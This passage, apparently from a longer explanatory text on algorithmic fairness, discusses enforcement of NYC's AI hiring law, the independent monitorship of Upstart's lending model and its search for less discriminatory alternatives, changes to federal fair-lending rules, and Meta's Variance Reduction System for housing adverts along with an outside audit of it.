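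The law was weakly enforced in its first two years. Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action. In June of that year the head of the enforcing agency described an "education-first approach" to the city council. She said that her staff were not experts in artificial intelligence or discrimination, that the law had come with no new resources, and that there had been few complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The small number of complaints offers little reassurance, because a rejected applicant cannot know how a tool treated everyone else.

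In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his auditors found 17 possible violations at 32 companies, where the city's enforcement agency had found one.

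In the autumn of 2026 the agency's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws (The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes the agency's larger budget, additional staff and new research division for data-heavy investigations, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but unless the rules on pooling also change, those audits could still miss disparities like the ones at pymetrics.

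## Upstart's loans: searching for an equally good model with smaller disparities

Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics could have built equally useful hiring models with smaller disparities. At Upstart, an American company that assesses loan applications, outside investigators had enough access to check. The law firm Relman Colfax tested Upstart's lending model from December 2020 to March 2024. It found that the model approved black applicants less often than white ones and that an alternative model narrowed the gap. Upstart did not agree that such an alternative was accurate enough.

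### How the monitorship began

Upstart assesses applicants for personal loans on behalf of banks and investors, using credit records and less common data such as education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended historically black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but began grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes instead of their students' entrance-exam scores. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as the rest.

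Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, then appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*

The monitor, Relman Colfax, describes the methods mainly in the second of its four reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021). Upstart's software predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early (early repayment costs investors interest). It turns these predictions into an interest rate and refuses anyone whose rate is above the lender's maximum. A lender with a higher maximum approves more people but charges the additional borrowers higher rates, so a disparity in approvals can become a disparity in prices.

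### The three-step test

The monitor followed the test that American courts use for disparate impact:

1. Does the model disproportionately disadvantage a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. Could a less discriminatory alternative serve that need?

In a lawsuit, the plaintiff has to prove the first and third points, and the lender has to prove the second. The monitor assumed that Upstart could prove the second point, because predicting default and early repayment is probably a legitimate need.

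For approvals, the monitor used the impact ratio, which it called the adverse impact ratio. A ratio below 0.90 led to a search for alternatives. For interest rates, it used the standardised mean difference:

(group's average rate − comparison group's average rate) / standard deviation of all rates

Here the cut-off was 0.30. If black borrowers paid 22% on average and white borrowers 20%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the result would be 0.33 and the gap would count. In both cases the gap also had to be too large to be explained by chance.

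The 0.90 cut-off is stricter than the four-fifths rule used in employment. The monitor reasoned that a lender can test changes to an automated model fairly easily, so even a moderate disparity justifies a search. A cut-off also leaves more alternatives to choose from. In one of the monitor's examples, a new model raises the ratio for black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a cut-off, the tiny loss for women might rule the new model out.

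The monitor did not adjust these figures for credit history. Even if a credit score predicts default, another measure may predict it equally well with less disparity. Adjusting for the score at the first step would hide the gap that the third step is meant to examine.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

American lenders usually don't record race outside mortgage lending, so the monitor relied on estimates that Upstart already used. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial mix of people who have a given surname, then updates it using where the applicant lives:

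P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (sum of the same product over all races)

Here is an invented applicant:

| | Share of people with this surname | Members per 100,000 living in this area | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50% | 20 | 10.00 | 78% |
| White | 45% | 5 | 2.25 | 18% |
| Other | 5% | 10 | 0.50 | 4% |

The products add up to 12.75, so the estimated probability that the applicant is black is 10 / 12.75, or 78%, compared with 50% based on the surname alone. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people with this surname are no more likely than others to live in the area.

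The monitor then counted this person as 0.78 of a black applicant and 0.18 of a white one, rather than labeling them black. The alternative is to assign people to a group only if their probability of belonging to it reaches some minimum, such as 80%.

Either approach can distort a disparity. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have an 80% chance of being black and another 1,000 each have a 20% chance, everyone else is white, and the probabilities are right. The lender approves 44% of the first thousand and 56% of the second. Two quite different situations would produce those figures:

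| What the lender does | True impact ratio | Ratio with proportional counting | Ratio with an 80% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves black and white people equally often within each thousand | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Approves 40% of black and 60% of white people in both | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Proportional counting is accurate only if race makes no difference to approval among people with the same estimated probability. If black applicants are approved less often than white applicants with similar names and addresses, which seems likely given differences in wealth, the method understates the gap. The lender's records can't show whether this is so. The monitor left out American Indian and multiracial applicants because the estimates for those groups were too unreliable.

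### A disparity without a proxy

In the first quarter of 2021, Upstart approved black applicants and women at lower rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio of black applicants' approval rate to their comparison group's was below 0.90. It was still below 0.90 in early 2022. No group's gap in interest rates reached 0.30. The exact figures are confidential.

The monitor also looked for close proxies. A close proxy is an input that helps a model solely or largely because it reveals a protected characteristic, and US law treats its use much like using the characteristic itself. The monitor trained models to predict race from Upstart's inputs and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines positive predictive value with the true positive rate. Random guesses based on the size of each group scored 0.434. A simple model with all of the inputs scored 0.495, and a more flexible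 one scored 0.480. No single input stood out as a strong predictor of race.

A model without proxies can still produce a racial gap, because many small differences can add up. Suppose a risk score is the sum of 25 unrelated inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages for black and white applicants differ by 0.1 in the same direction on each. No single input is much help in guessing an applicant's race. But the gap in the total is 2.5 and the standard deviation of the total is √25, or 5, so the standardised difference is 0.5.

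An input can also be unequally distributed across groups and still predict default within each one. Past missed payments are a likely example. The monitor found something similar with age, which Upstart's inputs did predict (an F1 score of 0.557, compared with 0.062 for guessing). When it trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, the inputs that predicted age still made a small but statistically significant contribution in at least one of the two models, so they were not solely stand-ins for age.

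The proxy test is weaker evidence than the finding about approvals. The monitor tested the inputs one at a time and as a set, but could not see whether any of the combinations Upstart's model forms internally revealed race. The racial labels were also estimates, and errors in them would tend to make the inputs look less informative about race than they are.

### Many models with similar accuracy

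The third step of the legal test makes sense only if a lender has a real choice of models, which it usually does. Many models can be about equally accurate but make different predictions for particular people, which is called model multiplicity. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that this lets developers choose between models on other grounds, including fairness.

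In this invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 800 applicants in group A and 700 in group B would repay.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants refused (A, B) | 80, 120 | 100, 100 |
| Bad applicants approved (A, B) | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| Total mistakes | 300 | 300 |
| Total loans | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Approval rates (A, B) | 78%, 62% | 75%, 65% |
| Impact ratio for B | 0.79 | 0.87 |

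The lender makes the same number of loans, and the same number go bad. If it had trained only Model 1, it might have concluded that narrowing the gap would make the model less accurate.

Multiplicity is common when inputs overlap, because a model that loses one input can get most of the same information from others. Upstart's inputs overlapped a great deal. When the monitor combined them into new variables that did not overlap, it could drop about 54% of the new variables and still keep more than 95% of the variation in the data.

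The monitor used this redundancy in its search. It picked a subset of Upstart's inputs, tuned the training settings, retrained the model, and measured its accuracy and disparities. An optimisation program then searched for better subsets. The monitor used estimated race to compare the finished models, but no model used race as an input.

It also decided in advance not to recommend a model that pushed another group past a cut-off, made an existing large disparity significantly worse, predicted risk much less accurately for some group, or performed "meaningfully worse" than Upstart's own model. Most of the later dispute was about what "meaningfully worse" meant.

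### How much accuracy may a lender lose?

Upstart judged its models by a confidential error metric that covered both default and early repayment, with lower scores being better. It used cross-validation, which splits past loans into equal parts called folds. Upstart trained the model on all but one fold, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until it had tested the model on every fold. The error varied from fold to fold, so the average was uncertain. The usual measure of that uncertainty is the standard error:

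standard error = standard deviation of the fold results / √(number of folds)

In the third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the monitor used five folds to calculate a standard error of 10 points for the model's average error. If the test were repeated on similar data, the average would fall within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time, and within 20 points about 95% of the time. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted performance anywhere in that range by using the model, so an alternative should count as good enough if its average error was no more than 10 points higher.

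Most of the alternatives either had errors too high even for the wider range or did not improve the impact ratios. The monitor looked more closely at two, comparing them with Upstart's model on 100,000 applicants and estimating the effect on business from a sample of 567,000.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within the 10-point range | Yes | No |
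| Impact ratio for black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Expected annual return for investors | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished. Model 2 predicted default as well as Upstart's model did. Most of Model 2's extra error was therefore probably in predicting early repayment, which matters to investors but isn't a sign that borrowers were getting loans they could not afford. Model 4 missed more people who went on to default, although it wrongly flagged fewer who repaid.

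The profit figures probably exaggerate the cost of using Model 2. They were calculated as if the predictions of Upstart's model were correct, so any model with different predictions appears to lose money. But the monitor's tests suggested that Upstart's model overestimated defaults. The public report also gives no impact ratios for either model, so outsiders can see roughly what Model 2 would have cost but not how much it would have reduced disparities.

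### The impasse

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's advice. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted the 0.90 cut-off and improved the testing it does before every update, and it searches for alternative models whenever a disparity crosses the cut-off. It did not accept the 10-point range, because it thought the range would make its models less accurate.

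Upstart compares two models directly, on the same folds. An invented example shows why this can give a different answer:

| Error in fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 480 | 500 | 520 | 490 | 510 | 500 |
| Alternative | 485 | 504 | 526 | 495 | 515 | 505 |
| Difference | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The standard error of the current model's average is about 7 points, so by the monitor's method an average of 505 is acceptable. But the alternative is worse in every fold, and the standard error of the difference between the models is only 0.3 points. The 7-point standard error comes from some folds being harder than others for both models.

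Upstart's method is better for testing whether an alternative is less accurate. The monitor replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter once a model is in use. The monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, where it did better in two of the five parts of the data. This supports the monitor's case only modestly, because the test covered a single quarter and the monitor had chosen the alternative's inputs using later data.

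The monitor also warned that if an alternative must exactly match the current model on the lender's chosen metric, lenders will rarely if ever adopt one. Developers optimise the current model for that metric, so nearly every alternative will score a little worse. Testing could then become "window-dressing". Some lenders accept a loss, such as a fall of up to 5% in a standard accuracy measure, because they would tolerate the same fall in an ageing model before rebuilding it.

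Upstart answered that, unlike an ordinary bank, it depends on outside investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. Nat Hoopes, its head of public policy, told American Banker that regulators had shown no sign of being comfortable with less accurate predictions of default. Stephen Hayes, a partner at Relman Colfax, said that lenders already use models whose accuracy fluctuates, and that if you think half a percentage point on a development metric determines whether you make a profit, you are "probably kidding yourself".

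The monitor seems right that some loss must be allowed, but a standard error is a poor way to set the limit. It measures the lender's uncertainty about its model, not how much error the business can tolerate. More testing shrinks the standard error, so a lender that tested less would have to accept worse alternatives. With 15 folds, the monitor's range would have been closer to 5 points. Upstart also said that it normally updates a model only for a gain of at least 1 point, so it can plausibly object to losing 4.8. It would be better to agree on a tolerable loss in money or defaults before anyone sees the alternatives.

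Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit program, which American law allows for disadvantaged groups. The program would have offered lower rates based on the applicant's neighbourhood. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it, without giving a view on its merits.

### What a search can prove

A search that finds a good alternative provides much stronger evidence on the third step than one that finds nothing. But the best of many models will usually look better than it is. Suppose 100 alternatives all have a true impact ratio of 0.85, and chance independently shifts each measured ratio by about 0.02. The highest measured ratio will typically be about 0.90. Testing the selected model on new applicants removes this selection bias.

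Failure to find an alternative may only mean that the search was too narrow. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that either produces a less discriminatory model or proves that none exists. The proof covers simple linear models, a given dataset and a set standard of performance. A lender might still find a less discriminatory model by using a different kind of model or collecting new data. A search also cannot measure how well a model identifies reliable borrowers whom earlier models refused, because the lender has no record of how they would have repaid.

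Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative will work, and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. One reason is that someone who already knows which borrowers repaid can write a rule that looks accurate and fair on those records but fails on new applicants. They also found mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a company can search for an alternative, but they consider these limits weak, which leaves a lender little excuse for not trying.

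Narrowing the approval gap can also introduce a calibration error. Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity implies that, for a globally calibrated score, narrowing the gap in average predicted risk shifts the calibration gap by a corresponding amount. This corrects an error if the old model overstated black applicants' risk relative to white applicants', but if the old model was already calibrated for both groups, the new one will understate black applicants' risk. The monitor had said it would reject alternatives that were much less accurate for one group, but it never tested Model 2 for this because Upstart had already moved on.

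### The law since July 2026

The monitorship took place when federal rules treated disparate impact in lending as a form of discrimination. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing such rules. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that disparate impact liability leads to race-oriented policies meant to rebalance outcomes. Trump also told the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides state laws on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

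The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then rewrote Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 21 July 2026, the regulation has stated that the Act does not provide for the "effects test", another name for disparate impact. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, including by using a neutral-looking criterion as a deliberate proxy. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit program.

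The bureau's main argument is that the Act, unlike some other discrimination laws, contains no language providing for disparate impact liability (WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*). It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the rule (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*), and adopted it as proposed.

The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Regulation B had recognised the effects test since 1977, and Congress amended the Act several times without removing it. Committee reports from the 1970s show that Congress wanted the test to apply to credit. The Act also forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, a phrase the Center links to the Supreme Court's reasoning when the Court first accepted disparate impact claims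 in employment.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. Relman Colfax filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026, and its clients include BLDS, the statistics firm that helped with the Upstart monitorship (Relman Colfax (2026)). The monitor's team therefore has a direct stake in the dispute. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. They must show that the rule directly interferes with their core work, which Mayer Brown (2026) identifies as the usual obstacle for organisations that sue. The Legal Defense Fund, which helped set up the monitorship, represents the plaintiffs in the second case, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

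The history favours the plaintiffs, but the wording may matter more to the present Supreme Court. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the first case to reach the Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the bureau.

Other laws still require lenders to consider disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. The Act applies to mortgages, other loans secured on a home and loans for home repairs, so a personal loan to fix a roof could be covered, but one to pay off a credit card would not. The federal housing department has proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation, but the 2015 ruling interprets the Act itself. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its own fair housing law in May 2026. For other credit, some states impose disparate impact liability through regulations or court decisions, and New York's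 financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may break state law.

A national lender therefore still has reasons to search for alternatives, though federal credit law now gives it less incentive to do so and may even make it cautious. The new official commentary on Regulation B also covers neutral criteria used as proxies with the intention of "advantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. An opponent might try to apply that wording to a lender that dropped an input because doing so raised approvals for black applicants. The lender's best answer would be that the new model applies the same rules to every applicant and does not use race or a proxy for it.

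## Meta's housing adverts: correcting disparities while the system runs

Upstart could test an alternative model on past loans before using it. Meta has less chance to test in advance, because who sees an advert on Facebook depends on its picture, its budget and what other advertisers are bidding that day. In January 2023 the company began correcting who saw housing adverts in the United States while the adverts were running. After the correction, the people who saw an advert were more like the audience it was aimed at, but outside researchers found that the correction also reduced the number of people the advert reached.

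### How an advert finds its viewers

An advertiser supplies the text and picture, chooses an audience, and sets a budget and a goal such as clicks. Meta then decides who in that audience sees the advert. Whenever a user reaches a space for an advert, Meta holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that user, and it usually bids on the advertisers' behalf. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for ranking them:

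total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to click, or to do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose a landlord and a shoe shop both bid $1 per click and have the same quality score. If Meta predicts that a woman has a 2% chance of clicking on the landlord's advert and a 3% chance of clicking on the shoe shop's, she sees the shoe shop's. A man with the opposite predictions sees the landlord's advert, although the landlord's target audience included both of them.

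In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) showed that this happens in practice. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts, keeping the chosen audience the same while varying the budget or the content. Adverts with very low budgets reached an audience over 55% male, while those with high budgets reached one under 45% male, probably because other advertisers were bidding more for women. Content had a larger effect than budget. A bodybuilding advert could reach an audience over 80% male, and a cosmetics advert one over 90% female.

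The researchers also made pictures more than 98% transparent, so that users saw a blank white square but software could still read the picture. Delivery still differed between stereotypically male and female pictures. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was very likely classifying the pictures and predicting who would respond.

Adverts for real jobs and homes were skewed too. At the extremes, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, and adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. With the same targeting and budget, some housing adverts reached an audience that was about 72% black, while others reached one that was about 51% black. Ali and colleagues point out that these figures describe their own adverts, not housing or job adverts in general.

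### The settlement

The federal housing department filed a complaint about Meta's housing adverts in August 2018, according to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with the company. When the housing department later sued, Facebook said there was "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. Meta has since acknowledged that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an advert, even without targeting by sex, age or postcode.

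The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. In its announcement, the department accused Meta of deliberately classifying users by protected characteristics and of running algorithms with a disparate impact. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed (Reuters, 2022). It also agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

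### Measuring the gap

The system compares two sets of impressions, an impression being one display of an advert to one user. The first set is the advert's own impressions so far. The second is all the impressions, from any advertiser, that people in the eligible audience received over the past 30 days. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has recently seen adverts on Meta. The gap between the two is called the variance, though it is not the statistical quantity of that name:

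variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of the advert's impressions − share of the eligible audience's impressions|

Suppose women receive half of the eligible audience's impressions, but only 400 of an advert's first 1,000. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%, the share of impressions that would have to move from men to women to close the gap. Meta calculates a separate variance for race, using four groups (black, Hispanic, white and other). It estimates race from surnames and postcodes, as Upstart does.

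Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues describe the system in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They suggest that its criterion resembles equal opportunity if everyone in the audience counts as qualified for the advert, and demographic parity otherwise. Demographic parity seems the better description, since living in a landlord's target area is weak evidence that someone wants to move.

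To protect privacy, Meta collects impressions in batches and adds random noise to each group's total in a batch before adding it to a running count. The noise accumulates, but more slowly than the impressions do. If each batch has 100 impressions and the noise is typically 10, the error is 10% of the total after one batch. After 100 batches, the error is about 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Adding noise only once, at the end, would leave an error of 0.1%, but the system needs counts while the advert is running. Imana and colleagues note that Meta has not published the batch size or the strength of the noise.

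### One adjustment

The correction changes the advert's bid for each user:

total bid = advertiser bid × multiplier + quality bid

Here the advertiser bid is what one impression is worth to the advertiser. Suppose the housing advert that has reached too few women is competing for a user who is probably a woman. Its advertiser bid is 1.0 cent and its quality bid is 0.4 cents, for a total of 1.4 cents, while the best rival's total is 1.8 cents. To match that, the housing advert needs a multiplier of (1.8 − 0.4) / 1.0 = 1.4 on its advertiser bid.

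Meta uses one fixed multiplier for all upward adjustments rather than calculating one for each auction. It chose a value that would have lifted a housing advert to the top in about 40% of past auctions. If that value is 1.5, the new total is 1.9 cents and the advert wins. For a user who is probably a man, the system may lower the bid instead. A multiplier of 0.5 would give a total of 0.9 cents, and the advert would probably lose.

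A single impression barely changes the overall share. If 400 of an advert's first 1,000 impressions went to women, reducing the variance from 10% to 5% over the next 200 would require 140 of those to go to women, bringing their total to 540 out of 1,200. An advert shown to too many men at first must therefore be shown disproportionately to women for a period.

### Learning without being told anyone's sex or race

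The part of the system that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the user, learned largely from what people click on, and the direction of the advert's latest gaps. It does not receive the user's sex or race. Timmaraju and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The reward for each batch is the number of impressions shown to under-served groups minus the number shown to over-served ones.

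Suppose an advert has reached too few women, and its next ten impressions go to seven women and three men. The reward is 4. The program receives this total but not each user's contribution, so it assigns each of the ten users a value and learns to make the values add up to 4. Over many batches, it learns which kinds of users tend to belong to the under-served group. In effect, it has to infer sex or race from behaviour. People usually worry about this kind of inference when a company removes race from its data, but here the correction depends on it.

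The system uses separate models for sex and race, and raises a bid only when both models indicate that it should. In one version, it lowers all other bids. If an advert had reached too few women and too few black users, that version would apparently lower its bid for a black man or a white woman, because only one of the two models would support raising it.

Meta tested the system on live adverts for two weeks. Among adverts with at least 300 impressions, the version that could lower bids reduced the share with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. For example, if 40% of adverts had exceeded the 10% threshold for race, about 18% would still exceed it. A version that could only raise bids reduced the share by 54% for sex and 30% for race. Simulations had predicted better results for both versions, partly because they did not fully reproduce the live auctions.

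### The targets and the results

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the share of housing adverts whose variance is within a limit. The table compares these targets with the results for May to August 2024 in Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent.

| Variance limit | Target, adverts with 300+ impressions | Result | Target, adverts with over 1,000 | Result |
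|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and its results for race had improved since the last four months of 2023, when Guidehouse reported coverage of 81.3% and 58.8% for adverts with at least 300 impressions. But in 2024, about one in six adverts with that many impressions still had a variance above 10% by race.

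Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but this is limited evidence that Meta's were accurate, because Guidehouse calculated its figures from totals that Meta supplied. It had no access to individual records and ran no test adverts. It checked Meta's methods on artificial data, where measuring the eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 users changed average coverage by less than one percentage point. Coverage was sensitive to the probability the surname method had to give before Meta assigned someone to a racial group. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50% because it is common practice.

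Guidehouse did not expect the noise to have raised Meta's coverage. Random errors could have raised it by pushing adverts that were just over a limit under it, but in this period more adverts were just under the limits than just over them.

Under the agreement that the Department of Justice announced in January 2023, oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have said publicly whether the system has kept running since then, or to what standard. The Fair Housing Act still forbids discrimination in housing adverts, but it does not set numerical targets for their delivery.

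### What the variance leaves out

The eligible audience may be skewed. If a landlord advertises only around a mostly white suburb and black users account for 5% of the eligible impressions, there is no gap to correct if they receive 5% of the advert's impressions. The baseline also gives more weight to people who see more adverts. Suppose an audience has 500 women who each saw 10 adverts last month and 500 men who each saw 30. Women make up half the audience but only a quarter of the baseline, so the system's target for them would be a quarter of the advert's impressions.

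An advert can stay within the 10% variance limit even if it is never shown to a small group. Suppose black users account for 8% of eligible impressions and white users for 60%. If black users receive none of the advert's impressions and white users receive 68%, with the other groups' shares unchanged, the variance is only 8%, even though the impact ratio for black users is zero.

Meta also measures sex and race separately, so the variance can miss fairness gerrymandering, just as a hiring audit can.

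Balanced impressions can also hide a disparity in how many people see an advert, so Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached instead. They give the example of an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Its impressions are balanced, but 100 times as many men have seen it. Even a count of people reached would not show who read the advert, who contacted the landlord or who got the home. A landlord who turned away every black applicant would not affect the variance.

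Another weakness of coverage is that an advert with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect from about 33,000 political adverts, assuming that housing adverts vary in size similarly. If Meta left the largest 19% uncorrected, as the 81% target for race would allow, 79% of all impressions would escape the correction. This shows that the targets have a loophole, but not that Meta uses it. The reviewer could check by reporting coverage separately for large and small adverts.

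### An outside test of the correction

Imana and colleagues also tested the system by running pairs of identical adverts, labelling one in each pair as housing to switch the correction on. The adverts were actually for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing adverts, which would have left no unlabelled version for comparison. Each advert ran for a day with a budget of $20, aimed at lists of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. The researchers ran 36 pairs, half to measure delivery by race and half to measure it by sex.

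In all 18 pairs for race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. For sex, it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

The researchers had to guess the baseline, and they used the average delivery of the corrected adverts, which makes those adverts look close to the target almost by definition. However, a separate check supports the result. The researchers' lists were half black and half white, but judging by Meta's figures for how many people it had matched to accounts, the audience was about 43% black. Black users received 42% of the corrected adverts' impressions. The check also shows a limit of the system, which kept delivery close to the racial makeup of an audience that had become unbalanced before the adverts ran.

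On average, the corrected adverts reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. The lower reach accounts for most of the higher cost, because reaching that many fewer people on the same budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. In four of the six tests with the hair product, both of the groups being compared saw less of the advert, which is levelling down.

This is good evidence that the correction had a cost, though its size is less certain. The tests were small and short, and the two adverts in a pair went to different people, whom other advertisers may have been bidding different amounts to reach. According to Meta's developer page *Ads and Commerce*, the housing label also brings other restrictions, so the label may not isolate the correction perfectly.

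Meta had also promised to extend the system to job and credit adverts (*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, 2023). With no label, 60% to 65% of the hair product advert's viewers were black. That share was 43% to 44% when Imana and colleagues labelled the advert as housing, and 55% to 60% when they labelled it as employment or credit. They tested only one advert this way, but the result suggests that the correction was much weaker where the settlement set no targets.

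In *Evaluating Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025), the civil-rights group Upturn used the audit to criticise Meta's efforts. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit or to Upturn's report. The paper by Meta's engineers reports the system's effect on variance but not on reach or cost.

### Would splitting the budget work better?

Imana and colleagues compared the system with a simpler method, in which they split the $20 equally among black women, black men, white women and white men and ran a separate advert for each group. In the great majority of tests, the separate adverts reached more people in every group than the corrected advert did for the same money.

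So the loss of reach was avoidable. But real landlords could not copy the method, because the settlement stops Meta from offering housing advertisers any way to target by race or sex. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates it already makes. That may be difficult, because the present system estimates race for batches of impressions. To split a budget, Meta would have to assign each user to a racial group before deciding what to show them, and the government had accused it of classifying users in just this way.

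The other suggestions seem easier to adopt. Meta could require that the correction not reduce an advert's total impressions, or pay part of the cost itself.

### Correcting before launch or during use

Correcting disparities while the system runs can address those that nobody could have tested for beforehand. Each housing advert has its own picture, budget and competitors, so a model that was balanced for last month's adverts might be skewed for today's. Amsterdam reweighed its model once, and the bias had reversed by the time of the pilot. Meta's system keeps measuring its results, so it would detect such a reversal and start correcting it.

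Meta can correct disparities while the system runs only because it learns almost immediately who has seen an advert. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and Amsterdam could not tell whether a flag was wrong until someone had investigated it. Continuous correction is therefore much easier for selection rates than for error rates, which may tempt organisations to correct what they can measure quickly instead of what matters most.

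The method can also fail in ways that a fixed correction does not. It needs some impressions before it can find a gap, and in tests by Imana and colleagues it took a few hours to have an effect. If a flat is let on the first morning, showing the advert to more women that afternoon does not help them. The system also responds to the direction of a gap but not its size, so a one-point gap gets the same correction as a 20-point gap. When an advert is nearly balanced, the privacy noise could make the system correct in the wrong direction.

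Errors in estimating race could do more lasting harm. If the surname method tends to classify black people in white neighbourhoods as white, the system could meet its target by showing adverts mainly to black people in black neighbourhoods. That would be a serious failure for housing adverts, and it would not show up in the variance.

Outsiders also find it harder to examine a correction that keeps changing. Anyone with access to a fixed model can run the same cases through it twice. But advertisers never learn how Meta adjusted their bids, and Imana and colleagues had to buy adverts to find out what the system did. The correction also leaves the underlying predictions unchanged, so the old disparities would probably return within hours if Meta switched it off.

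## Chatbots: measuring fairness where there is no single decision

A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes stories, fixes code and explains medical symptoms. Most of this work has no selection rate to compare, whereas Meta can count who saw a housing advert. Error rates are also hard to use, because a task such as writing a bedtime story has no single correct answer. Calibration needs a score, which a chatbot doesn't usually give. The developer also rarely knows a user's sex or race, so it couldn't sort the replies by group even if it had a way to grade them.

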